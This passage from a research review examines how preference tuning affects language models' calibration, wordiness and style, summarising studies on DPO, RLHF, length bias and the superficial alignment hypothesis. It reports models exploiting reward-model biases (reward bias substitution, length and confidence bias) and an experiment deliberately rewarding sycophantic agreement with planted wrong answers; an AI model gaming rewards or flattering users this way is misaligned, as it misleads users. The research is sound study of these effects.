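Expected reward is highest when p = 1, meaning the model always picks A, even though A is wrong 40 percent of the time. A KL penalty limits how far the model moves toward p = 1, but the reward itself does nothing to keep its probabilities calibrated.

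This example describes RLVR more directly than RLHF, and RLVR is not preference tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues say they have no reason to expect calibration after RLVR either, but they didn't test RLVR separately from the rest of post-training.

DPO is a less obvious case because its loss is also a negative logarithm. But this loss measures how well the model predicts which of two answers people preferred. Even a model that predicted this perfectly would have learned how often people choose each answer, which is different from how often each answer is true.

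The theory can be reconciled with the damage that Zhu and colleagues found after SFT. SFT uses a proper loss, but a proper loss only encourages calibration on text like the training data, and only while the loss on new text is still falling. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA for three passes over a small set of examples, then tested it on quite different material. The damage usually grew with each pass, as we would expect if the model was fitting its examples too closely. Nakkiran and colleagues give much the same explanation for overconfident image classifiers, which developers often keep training after the loss on new images has started to rise.

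### Reasoning can look like damage from tuning

The theory also predicts that a model may be badly calibrated if it reasons before answering, because it can't predict its conclusion in advance. Nakkiran and colleagues found this even in base models. On GSM8K, base models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident. The most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but its share was well below 100 percent because errors in reasoning led many attempts to other answers. The same models were well calibrated when they had to answer immediately.

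If a researcher lets a chat model reason but makes the base model answer immediately, the chat model may look worse calibrated even if post-training had no effect on calibration. The comparison of the three Mistral versions avoids this problem because all three answered in the same style.

According to the theory, nothing in the training objective protects calibration, but this doesn't establish how much harm preference tuning does. In this study, the direct evidence of harm from DPO comes from one model family.

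### Do people reward confidence?

Preference tuning could also make a model overconfident because people or reward models favor confident answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jixuan Leng and others, which found that reward models used for PPO often score confident answers higher regardless of whether the answers are correct. The RLHF objective greatly amplifies small differences in reward, so even a slight bias could have a large effect on how a model words its answers.

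The bias could arise when raters don't know the correct answer. For example, a rater who doesn't know the capital of Kazakhstan might compare "Astana" with "I think it's Almaty, but I'm not certain", and may well pick the first because it sounds more knowledgeable. Since confident answers are often correct, the reward model could learn from many such comparisons to favor confidence, and it would then give the same bonus to a confident mistake.

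The bias can also be toward less confidence. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged because they had told their contractors to reward humility. A developer who wanted less confident answers could ask raters to favor them.

Xiao and colleagues propose a different mechanism, preference collapse, which is their term for a tuned model's habit of favoring one answer far more strongly than people do. They argue that this habit carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. Their tuned models do show this overconfidence, but it would look much the same if another part of post-training had caused it, so we can't tell from this result whether preference collapse is the cause.

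The two explanations apply to different kinds of confidence. A liking for confident language would mostly affect a model's stated confidence, while preference collapse would affect its token probabilities.

### Repairing calibration after tuning

Developers can often reverse much of the damage. Xiao and colleagues tried several repairs on models already trained with DPO, including temperature scaling and two kinds of further fine-tuning. One kind was ordinary SFT on the correct answer letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The other also trained the model to predict the text of the questions, and added a loss term that penalized calibration error. The table shows the calibration error on new questions from the same sources.

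| Model | After DPO | Temperature scaling | SFT on answers | SFT on questions and answers, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 |

Temperature scaling removed about 40 to 60 percent of the calibration error. SFT on answers removed more for all three models, especially Tülu 3, and raised accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. The other kind of fine-tuning raised accuracy from about 62 percent to more than 80 percent, but left more calibration error than SFT on answers did.

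Some of these gains were specific to the kind of question used in training. On ARC-Challenge, a separate set of science questions, temperature scaling reduced Tülu 3's error from 0.121 to 0.068, and SFT on answers reduced it to 0.069. SFT on answers was still clearly better for OLMo 2 and Mistral. The large improvement in accuracy mostly disappeared, with Tülu 3, for example, improving only from 78 to 80 percent.

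The repairs did not undo the preference tuning. GPT-4 compared each model's responses from before and after SFT on answers, and chose the repaired model's response 52 percent of the time for Tülu 3, 62 percent for OLMo 2 and 47 percent for Mistral. A model can therefore keep the behavior that people liked and still have useful token probabilities.

SFT repaired calibration here, though it had damaged it for Zhu and colleagues. The training examples this time were exam questions with correct answers, in the same format as the test. Minimizing a proper loss on these examples directly trains a model to be calibrated on exam questions, while minimizing the same loss on Alpaca's replies does not. All these repairs concern multiple-choice questions, and Xiao and colleagues leave free-form answers to future work.

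### Models trust their own answers too much

Stated confidence also has problems. After measuring token probabilities, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the same models how likely each of the four MMLU options was to be correct. They measured confidence using P(True), a stated percentage, and a choice from seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

Averaged over the six models, the error for P(True) rose from 0.10 for the base models to 0.29 for the post-trained models with the chat template. The error for stated percentages rose from 0.39 to 0.61. A model that always said "100 percent" would have an error of 0.75, because only one option in four is correct. Stated percentages were therefore already poor before post-training.

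Earlier work by Katherine Tian and others found that, in tuned models, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. The new figures don't necessarily contradict this. Asking about every option means three quarters of the questions concern wrong answers, which is a hard test for a model that tends to agree with whatever it is shown.

They then tested whether the models' confidence depends on who seems to have given the answer. One version of the prompt put an answer in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, and the other put the same answer in the user's message. The models were more confident when the answer seemed to be their own, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases. Exactly one of the four options is correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100 percent. Depending on the method,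 the total was 198 to 315 percent when the answers appeared as the model's own and 135 to 243 percent when they came from the user.

This is the opposite of what we would expect from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. That would be partly reasonable in normal use, since models usually give the answer they consider most likely. In this test, however, the researchers presented every option as the model's own answer, including ones it would never have chosen, so the numbers may overstate the problem. The effect also appeared on questions without listed options, though it was usually smaller. It appeared in GPT-5.2 too, with stated confidence 11 percentage points higher for answers in the assistant's turn.

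One remedy based on this finding is to copy the model's answer into a new user message and ask how likely it is to be correct. On MMLU, this lowered the average error by 0.10 for P(True) and 0.18 for stated percentages, with no retraining. The experiment doesn't show that preference tuning causes the bias, because SFT also teaches a model which turns are its own, and the researchers did not test the stages separately.

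### An attempt to cause overconfidence with rewards

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, a workshop paper from April, Sahoo (2026) tested whether rewards cause overconfidence by deliberately rewarding it. During training, Qwen3 8B earned 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, lost 1 point for contradicting it, and earned up to half a point extra for confident language. For comparison, Sahoo trained a second copy with SFT on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers.

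Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the calibration error was 0.097 for the starting model, 0.099 after SFT and 0.103 after the sycophancy training. The total increase of 0.006 is much smaller than the uncertainty range for each figure, which is about 0.05 wide. The sycophantic model's error was not statistically significantly different from the starting model's (p = 0.38) or the SFT model's (p = 0.41). Sahoo acknowledges this and describes the effect as a trend that needs confirmation.

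The result doesn't show that rewards are harmless either. The model was resistant to the training, having corrected the planted mistake in two of three sample prompts before it began, and the training lasted only 750 steps. The experiment also rewarded words that sound certain but measured the probabilities of the letters A to D on questions with no planted answer. A model could have learned to sound much more certain without any change in those probabilities.

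## Does preference tuning make models wordy?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared the length in tokens of models' answers before and after RLHF in three experiments. Each experiment started from an SFT version of LLaMA 7B and used PPO, but the preference data differed. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, with human judgments of which answer was better. Stack contains answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange forums and treats the answer with more upvotes as the preferred one. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each conversation, with added instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs" when it wrote the one to be rejected.

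The average answer got longer in all three experiments, rising from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

### How much of the reward gain came from length?

The reward models also scored the new answers higher. To see how much of this gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average rewards of the old and new answers within each band. They averaged the differences across bands, giving more weight to bands with more answers. If RLHF had improved the answers in ways unrelated to length, the new answers should have scored higher than old ones of the same length.

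An invented example with two bands shows how the calculation works. Suppose 80 percent of the SFT model's answers are short and earn a reward of 1.0, while the rest are long and earn 2.0. After RLHF, only 20 percent are short, and the rewards are 1.1 for short answers and 2.1 for long ones. The average reward rises from 1.2 to 1.9, a gain of 0.7. But within each band it rises by only 0.1, so about 14 percent of the gain is unrelated to length. The rest comes from writing long answers more often.

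In the real experiments, the share of the reward gain that length did not explain was 2 percent on WebGPT, 53 percent on Stack and 27 percent on RLCD. Stack's SFT answers were already close to the maximum length, so there was less reward to gain by writing more.

The 2 percent figure is less reliable than it looks because few of the RLHF model's answers on WebGPT and Stack were as short as the SFT model's, leaving few length bands in which to compare the two. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty, which kept WebGPT answers to an average of 120 tokens. In this analysis, length left 15 percent of the gain unexplained on WebGPT, 57 percent on Stack and 19 percent on RLCD.

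A longer answer may earn a higher reward because it explains more, but this method would still attribute the difference to length. Some of the gain attributed to length may therefore reflect better answers.

### Rewarding nothing but length

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

An answer of exactly the target length scores 1, and an answer of half that length scores 0.5. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For comparison, the researchers also sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest, with no further training. AI judges designed to imitate human raters compared each method's answers with ordinary SFT answers to 500 prompts. The table gives the average length in tokens, followed by the share of comparisons won.

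| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, longest of eight | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |
| PPO, learned reward | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO, length-only reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. A win rate from 500 comparisons has a standard error of about 2 points, so the small differences between their win rates could be due to chance.

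Training toward a length must have changed something besides length that the judges liked, so longer answers alone don't explain RLHF's gains. Choosing the longest of eight SFT answers did worse than the length-only model on WebGPT and RLCD, even though the chosen answers were longer. On WebGPT, the length-only model won 56 percent of comparisons with the SFT model, with answers only 18 tokens longer.

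Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was responsible. A model can reach a target length by repeating itself, but repetitive text is usually improbable under the starting model, so the penalty discourages it. Adding detail lengthens the answer with a smaller penalty. In the last row of the table, answers on WebGPT and RLCD got longer without the penalty and won less often, which fits this explanation. Picking the longest of eight samples has no such safeguard and may simply select the one that rambles most.

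These experiments used 7-billion-parameter models trained with LoRA, and the judges may have had a length bias of their own. The learned reward models were also weak, especially on WebGPT, where the reward model picked the human-preferred answer only 61.5 percent of the time. Matching it with a simple formula is little evidence of what models could learn from a better reward model.

### How a small skew in the data grows

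People preferred longer answers in these datasets, but only slightly. The table compares how often the preferred answer was the longer one with how closely the reward model's scores followed length. The correlations are averages over sets of eight answers to the same prompt. A correlation of 1 means that reward rises exactly in step with length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is the longer one | 56% | 60% | 63% |
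| Reward model picks the preferred answer | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

WebGPT's data had the smallest skew toward longer answers, but its reward model had the strongest correlation between length and score. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' predictions for each training pair. On most pairs, the two scores stayed close throughout training, which suggests that the models learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually scored higher, as it did in nearly all of the pairs that the models got badly wrong. Length is easy to detect, so a reward model may rely on it when it fails to learn why people preferred one answer to another.

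RLHF then amplifies the bias, as it does other small differences in reward. The penalty strength here was 0.04, so if the longer of two equally good answers scored 0.1 higher, the ideal model would multiply the odds in that answer's favor by about 12.

If skewed data is the cause, balancing the data should help. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one, by similar margins. This worked very well on Stack, where RLHF with the new reward model shortened the answers to 148 tokens, well below the SFT model's 203, and the judges preferred them to the ordinary RLHF answers 57 percent of the time. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length barely changed, at 0.62. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6 percent, hardly better than guessing, so that data may have contained little for it to learn apart from length.

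The kind of preference matters too. When the same team trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness judgments, its scores fell as answers got longer (a correlation of about −0.3), and RLHF did not lengthen the answers. A short refusal is usually harmless. Preference tuning therefore doesn't always make models wordy. In these experiments, it did so when the preference data was about helpfulness and longer answers tended to be preferred.

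### How DPO lengthens answers

DPO can also lengthen answers, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In Singhal and colleagues' three settings, it raised the average answer length to 164, 248 and 68 tokens, in each case a smaller increase than PPO produced.

Preference tuning can lengthen a model's answers by much more than the length difference in its training data. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human preferences. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's conversations, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and a weaker KL penalty made them longer still.

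A difference of three or four tokens seems too small to explain this. To find the cause, Park and colleagues examined the implicit reward, which DPO calculates from the change in an answer's probability. This reward had little or no relationship with length for answers in the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of its variation for the model's own answers. They concluded that the bias appears when the model writes answers unlike those in its training data, much as a reward model can fail on unfamiliar text.

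Some of that relationship is arithmetic, however. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens. Each token in a tuned model's answer is, on average, somewhat more probable under the tuned model than under the original, so a longer answer adds up to a larger implicit reward. We would expect this in any model that training has changed, whether or not it had become wordy.

The same sum could also distort the training itself, according to Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*. DPO compares

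β × Σ log(new / starting probability of each token in the preferred answer)

with the same sum for the rejected answer. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training has made every token in both about 2 percent more likely. The logarithm of each ratio is then about 0.02, so the sums are 6 and 2. With β = 0.1, the difference is 0.4, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the preferred answer a 60 percent chance of winning. The model appears to have learned the preference, although it has treated every token alike. If the preferred answer were the short one, the same change would lower its chance to 40 percent.

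Lu and colleagues argue that pairs with a longer preferred answer therefore have too much influence on training. That doesn't follow from the sum alone, because DPO makes smaller adjustments for pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. But their experiments show that length differences can distort DPO. They trained the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B on 27,000 preference pairs, selected so that the preferred answer was always the shorter one. Its score on IFEval, the test of exact instructions, fell from 37 to 6. When they changed the method to sample the same number of tokens from both answers in a pair before calculating the sums, training on the same pairs gave a score of 34.

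Sampling equal numbers of tokens shortened answers only a little when the model was trained on the full dataset. The SFT model averaged 262 tokens on a set of open-ended requests, and ordinary DPO raised this to 372. Equal sampling lowered it to 339, which undid less than a third of the increase. Most of the extra length must therefore have come from something else, such as the preferences in the data.

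Park and colleagues use a more direct remedy, subtracting a penalty for each token from the reward that DPO is supposed to learn. Training on a pair then has less effect when the preferred answer is the longer one and more effect when it is the shorter one. With this change, Tülu 2's answers averaged 250 tokens, slightly fewer than before preference tuning.

The effect of DPO on answer length also depends on the starting model. When Lu and colleagues used the same preference data to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, its average answer went from 421 to 422 tokens. They attribute this to Meta's thorough earlier post-training, which included both RLHF and DPO. The model's answers may also have been long enough already that training on the pairs didn't lengthen them.

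### Are longer answers worse?

If people prefer longer answers because they contain more information, a model that learns to write them has improved. Some of the extra length is useful. On disputed questions, for example, Llama 2 Chat's answers were longer partly because they combined several viewpoints that the base model would have given in separate answers.

But judges can like shorter answers just as much. When Singhal and colleagues rescaled the rewards during training on WebGPT, the answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230, and judges preferred them to the ordinary RLHF answers 49 percent of the time. On RLCD, the same change shortened the average answer only from 94 tokens to 82, but the shorter answers won just 41 percent of comparisons. How much a model can shorten its answers without making them worse evidently depends on the task and on what else changes with the length.

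Park and colleagues found that wordiness could hinder other improvements. On Anthropic's conversations, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. GPT-4, the judge, rated the model highest at that point. Further training made the answers longer but no better. With the length penalty, the answers improved steadily over two passes, and the final model outperformed the ordinary DPO model with answers almost half as long.

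A model can also become too terse. One method that Lu and colleagues tested, SimPO, averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of adding them up, which removes the advantage of longer answers. Pythia, trained with SimPO on Anthropic's conversations, gave answers that averaged 15 tokens. In one case, the preferred answer in the data offered to provide some links, but the model wrote only "Sure!"

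### What experts prefer when length is reversed

It is hard to tell whether people like length itself, because good answers are often longer. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate length from quality in *JudgmentBench*. They had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 realistic legal tasks, with instructions calling for excellent, good or intermediate work. Fifty-one practicing lawyers then compared or scored the answers. When comparing pairs, the lawyers preferred the answer meant to be better 67 percent of the time, but that answer was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the pairs.

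For 300 pairs, Yang and colleagues therefore kept the excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one, aiming to make it longer than the excellent answer by as many words as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new target was 2,000. Lawyers who had judged the original pairs then judged the new ones.

The excellent answers lost much of their advantage. Yang and colleagues estimated how much of the original preference was associated with length by assuming that being longer had helped the excellent answers as much as being shorter now hurt them, and that nothing else had changed. On these assumptions, length was associated with about 66 percent of the original advantage over chance. For example, it would account for about 11 points of a 17-point advantage.

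Yang and colleagues caution that this may not be a bias. Legal work is often better when it covers more exceptions and details, which takes more words. A model asked to write 2,000 words instead of 1,000 may well cover more of them. If so, the rewritten answer was better and the second assumption was wrong. To rule this out, someone would have to lengthen the answers without adding anything useful, and have experts check the additions.

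The amount of extra length didn't seem to matter much. In the original comparisons, the lawyers preferred the better answer 64 percent of the time when the two were closest in length and 66 percent of the time when they were furthest apart. If the lawyers were biased toward length, they probably tended to choose the longer document regardless of how much longer it was.

### AI judges and length-controlled scores

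If a judge is biased toward longer answers, a model can appear to improve just by becoming wordier. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which GPT-4 favored longer answers over shorter ones of similar quality. In one, by Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee, each question contained its own answer, so no calculation was needed. GPT-4 tended to prefer long answers with unnecessary calculations, even when the long answer was wrong and the short one was right.

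AI judges don't always favor longer answers. In Lu and colleagues' experiments with Anthropic's conversations, GPT-4 preferred ordinary DPO answers, which averaged 250 tokens, to SFT answers 74 percent of the time. It preferred SimPO answers, which averaged 15 tokens, 79 percent of the time. Answers from a method that combined DPO with SFT averaged 41 tokens and did best, winning 86 percent of comparisons.

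AlpacaEval, a widely used test of chat models, has an AI judge compare a model's answers with those of a reference model. Yann Dubois and others introduced a length-controlled version in 2024. It fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length, then removes the length term to estimate how often the chat model would win if both answers were equally long. According to Borisov and colleagues, this made the scores harder to manipulate by asking a model to write more. The change also brought the scores closer to the rankings of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers.

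The two kinds of score can lead to different conclusions about the same training. The next table shows both kinds for the versions of Tülu 2 13B that Lu and colleagues tested.

| Version | Average length | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 262 | 5.1% | 10.0% |
| DPO | 372 | 10.7% | 15.0% |
| DPO with equal numbers of tokens | 339 | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| DPO with a charge for length | 250 | 7.5% | 13.4% |

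DPO raised both win rates by at least 5 points, so its advantage over SFT was not just due to the judge's bias toward longer answers. The model in the last row is even better evidence, because it wrote slightly less than the SFT model and its length-controlled win rate was still 3.4 points higher, about two thirds of the gain from ordinary DPO. It looks much less successful on the ordinary win rate because its competitor is wordier.

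Length control has the same weakness as the length bands in Singhal and colleagues' analysis. If an answer won because it included an important 40-word warning, the correction may attribute some of that deserved win to length. The corrected score is also an estimate, since nobody has asked the model for shorter answers and checked that they are as good.

### Newer reward models can have the opposite bias

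Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now choose their preference data to avoid it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this had worked in five reward models, four of them near the state of the art. They used school mathematics problems because a correct solution stays correct when padded. For each problem they collected an incorrect solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one just as often when the correct one is padded.

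All five models had a length bias, but not all in the same direction. The oldest, based on a model called DeBERTa, picked the correct solution no more often than chance at its normal length, but much more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models picked the correct solution less often when it was padded, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection.

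The direction of the bias can also depend on the text. One of the overcorrecting models, a Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers on RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models. The correlation between length and score was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Longer answers in that test may deserve higher scores, so the correlation alone doesn't show a bias. Still, the model may penalize length in padded arithmetic but not in ordinary requests.

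Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining. They recorded the reward model's internal activations for padded and unpadded solutions and averaged each group. The difference between the averages is a direction that roughly represents padding. They removed each activation's component along that direction before the model calculated its score. This narrowed the gap between padded and unpadded solutions in both kinds of model, and average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

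Fein and colleagues tested only the reward models and did not train language models against them, so the results don't show how wordy a current assistant would become. They do show that the 2023 explanation, that reward models favor long answers and RLHF amplifies this preference, no longer fits every reward model that developers use.

### Fixing length can make a model overconfident

Shortening a model's answers can also have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) further trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct against the same Skywork reward model, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. In some runs they subtracted a length penalty of 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward. They repeated each setting four times. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

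| Measure | No charge | Charge of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answering freely | 56% | 41% |

In the third row, 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change, so someone who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the repair worked.

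Without a length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the starting model. The penalty therefore caused the damage, rather than RLHF itself, at least in this setting.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When developers remove one feature that a reward model wrongly favors, training can exploit another. Their explanation here is that expressing doubt takes words. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra" is much longer than "Canberra", so a length penalty discourages hedging. Reward models also penalize hedging. In Fein and colleagues' tests, they recognized correct answers about 23 percentage points less often, on average, when the answers began with an admission of uncertainty.

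This could explain the rise in stated confidence, but it less obviously explains the 15-point drop on TriviaQA. A model that writes less may also recall fewer related facts before it answers. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, which already penalized padding in mathematics. A length penalty may do less harm with a reward model that favors long answers.

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't rule out substitution, however good the scores. They construct four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test results, and differ only in the language model that training starts from. In one case the correction works, in another it works but strengthens a second bias, and in the other two it makes the final model worse. The test can't distinguish these cases because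 training pushes each model toward answers that the fixed collection may not represent. The remedy is to train a language model with the corrected reward model, or at least use the reward model to select among a language model's answers, and then measure other features as well as length.

They also rechecked an earlier method for removing length bias. Across a whole set of open-ended requests, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But when they compared answers to the same request, all four of the newer reward models favored shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, this preference was stronger than their original preference for longer or shorter answers. RLHF works by comparing answers to the same request, so length bias in those comparisons is what matters for training.

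### How wordy are current chatbots?

In January 2026, Borisov and colleagues published YapBench, a test of how much assistants write when a short answer would do. Its 304 prompts are of three kinds: unclear messages, such as a row of dots, that ideally get a brief request for clarification; factual questions with a one-word or one-number answer; and requests for a single line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest reply that was still correct and clear, and counted how many more characters a model used. To get a model's overall score, they took its median excess for each kind of prompt and averaged the three medians.

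Of the 76 assistants tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the least wordy. Its overall score was 23 extra characters, compared with 45 for the runner-up, a version of Kimi K2, and 51 for GPT-4. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered in one word. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 also gave the planet's diameter and compared its size with that of other planets.

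The number of extra characters depended on both the model and the kind of prompt. GPT-5.2 typically used 190 extra characters on unclear messages and 21 on requests for code, while GPT-4 used 44 and 82. A model may therefore seem wordy to one user and concise to another who asks for different things.

Newer models were slightly wordier on average, but the correlation between release date and YapBench score was only 0.21 across the 57 models with known dates. A correlation that small among so few models could easily be due to chance, and release date would explain only about 4 percent of the variation in scores. YapBench also gives no credit for useful additions and doesn't check whether answers are correct, so a short wrong answer gets a perfect score.

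YapBench tested only finished assistants, so we can't tell from its results which training stage made some models wordier than others. The developers used different base models, SFT examples, preference data and reinforcement learning, and most have not published the details. SFT alone could teach a model to add facts about Jupiter's diameter if its example answers did so. Preference tuning could then strengthen the habit, leave it unchanged or reduce it. The test also used no system prompt, the instructions that a company normally adds before a user's message, so some of these models may be less wordy in the products people use.

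GPT-3.5 Turbo's result does count against the simplest version of the claim. The model belongs to the family behind the original ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, so a model can go through RLHF and still answer in one word. Running the same prompts on the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of an open family such as Olmo 3 could show what each training stage contributes.

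## Does preference tuning teach only style?

Preference tuning can greatly change the length of a model's answers, which is one feature of style. Some people say that style is all it changes. This claim usually comes from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

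### The test with 1,000 examples

To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on just 1,000 examples and called the result LIMA. They took 400 answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 stories from Reddit. They wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

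Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. LIMA won or tied 43 percent of the comparisons with GPT-4, 46 percent with Anthropic's Claude, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with text-davinci-003. More data of the same kind didn't seem to help. When the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT's grades for its answers stayed about the same. But adding 30 conversations, a new kind of example, to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in live conversations from 45 to 76 percent.

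LIMA was trained only with SFT, so its success is not direct evidence about preference tuning. The comparison with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, can't show how much RLHF added to that model or would have added to LIMA, because the two started from different base models.

### The argument from few examples

The argument from LIMA to the hypothesis has three steps:

1. A small number of examples is enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.
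2. So few examples can't teach a model much, so it must already have had the knowledge and skill it needed.
3. What the examples did teach it must therefore have been style.

Anyone who applies this to preference tuning must also assume that preference tuning works like SFT on a small dataset. That is a large assumption, because preference datasets can be large (Tülu 3 8B's covered about 271,000 prompts) and training on comparisons can have quite different effects from imitation.

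### Enough examples for what?

Whether 1,000 examples are enough depends on the task. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, from 100 to as many as 10,000. They measured accuracy on school mathematics, programming, exact instructions and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy roughly followed a power law,

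accuracy ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. Accuracy can't go above 100 percent, so the curve must flatten eventually, but it was still rising well beyond 1,000 examples.

To see what the models were learning, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. After 100 examples, the models had mostly stopped making formatting mistakes. Errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the training set grew to 1,000 examples and then to its full size.

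They also fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems from GSM8K. The LIMA copy got 14.7 percent of new GSM8K problems right, and the mathematics copy got 46.5 percent. Yet GPT-4o, using the judging instructions from the LIMA study, rated the LIMA copy's answers better 84 percent of the time and the mathematics copy's better less than 1 percent of the time. On the multi-step questions, however, it rated the more accurate model better. The LIMA study relied on this kind of comparison, so if judges respond mostly to style, 1,000 examples that teach style will look sufficient.

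These results count against the claim that a few examples are always enough. They don't show that SFT created the models' mathematical ability, because the additional examples could have helped the models use what they had learned in pretraining. Another test by the researchers suggests that this happens. They wrote questions about 100 news events that took place after Llama 3 8B's pretraining cutoff. The base model answered 8 percent of the direct questions correctly. After SFT on multi-step questions that contained nothing about these events, it answered 32 percent correctly, presumably because it had become better at giving an answer, or at guessing one from what it already knew.

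### Which tokens change?

If alignment mainly teaches style, a base model and its tuned version should differ mostly on stylistic words. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. (They are not the Lin and colleagues who studied the alignment tax.) They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, then checked where it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

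The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent of the time. Tokens the base model ranked lower were often words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or parts of refusals and safety warnings. Words that carried information, such as the name of a dog breed, were mostly ones the base model would also have produced. The two models' choices matched more often as an answer went on.

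The base model's agreement with the chat model on 77.7 percent of tokens is good evidence that it already had much of the knowledge in the chat model's answers. It is weaker evidence that the training was superficial, because the base model predicted each token after being given the chat model's preceding text. If we treat each token as independent, two models with this rate of agreement will agree on 20 tokens in a row less than 1 percent of the time. On its own, the base model might have written a different answer after the first few words. Counting tokens also gives every token the same weight, although a changed digit can matter much more than a changed greeting.

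None of the three pairs of models in this study isolates the effect of preference tuning. Two of the tuned models, Vicuna and Mistral Instruct, had been through SFT only. The third, Llama 2 Chat, had been through both SFT and RLHF, so either could have taught it to write "Thank".

### Replacing the training with a prompt

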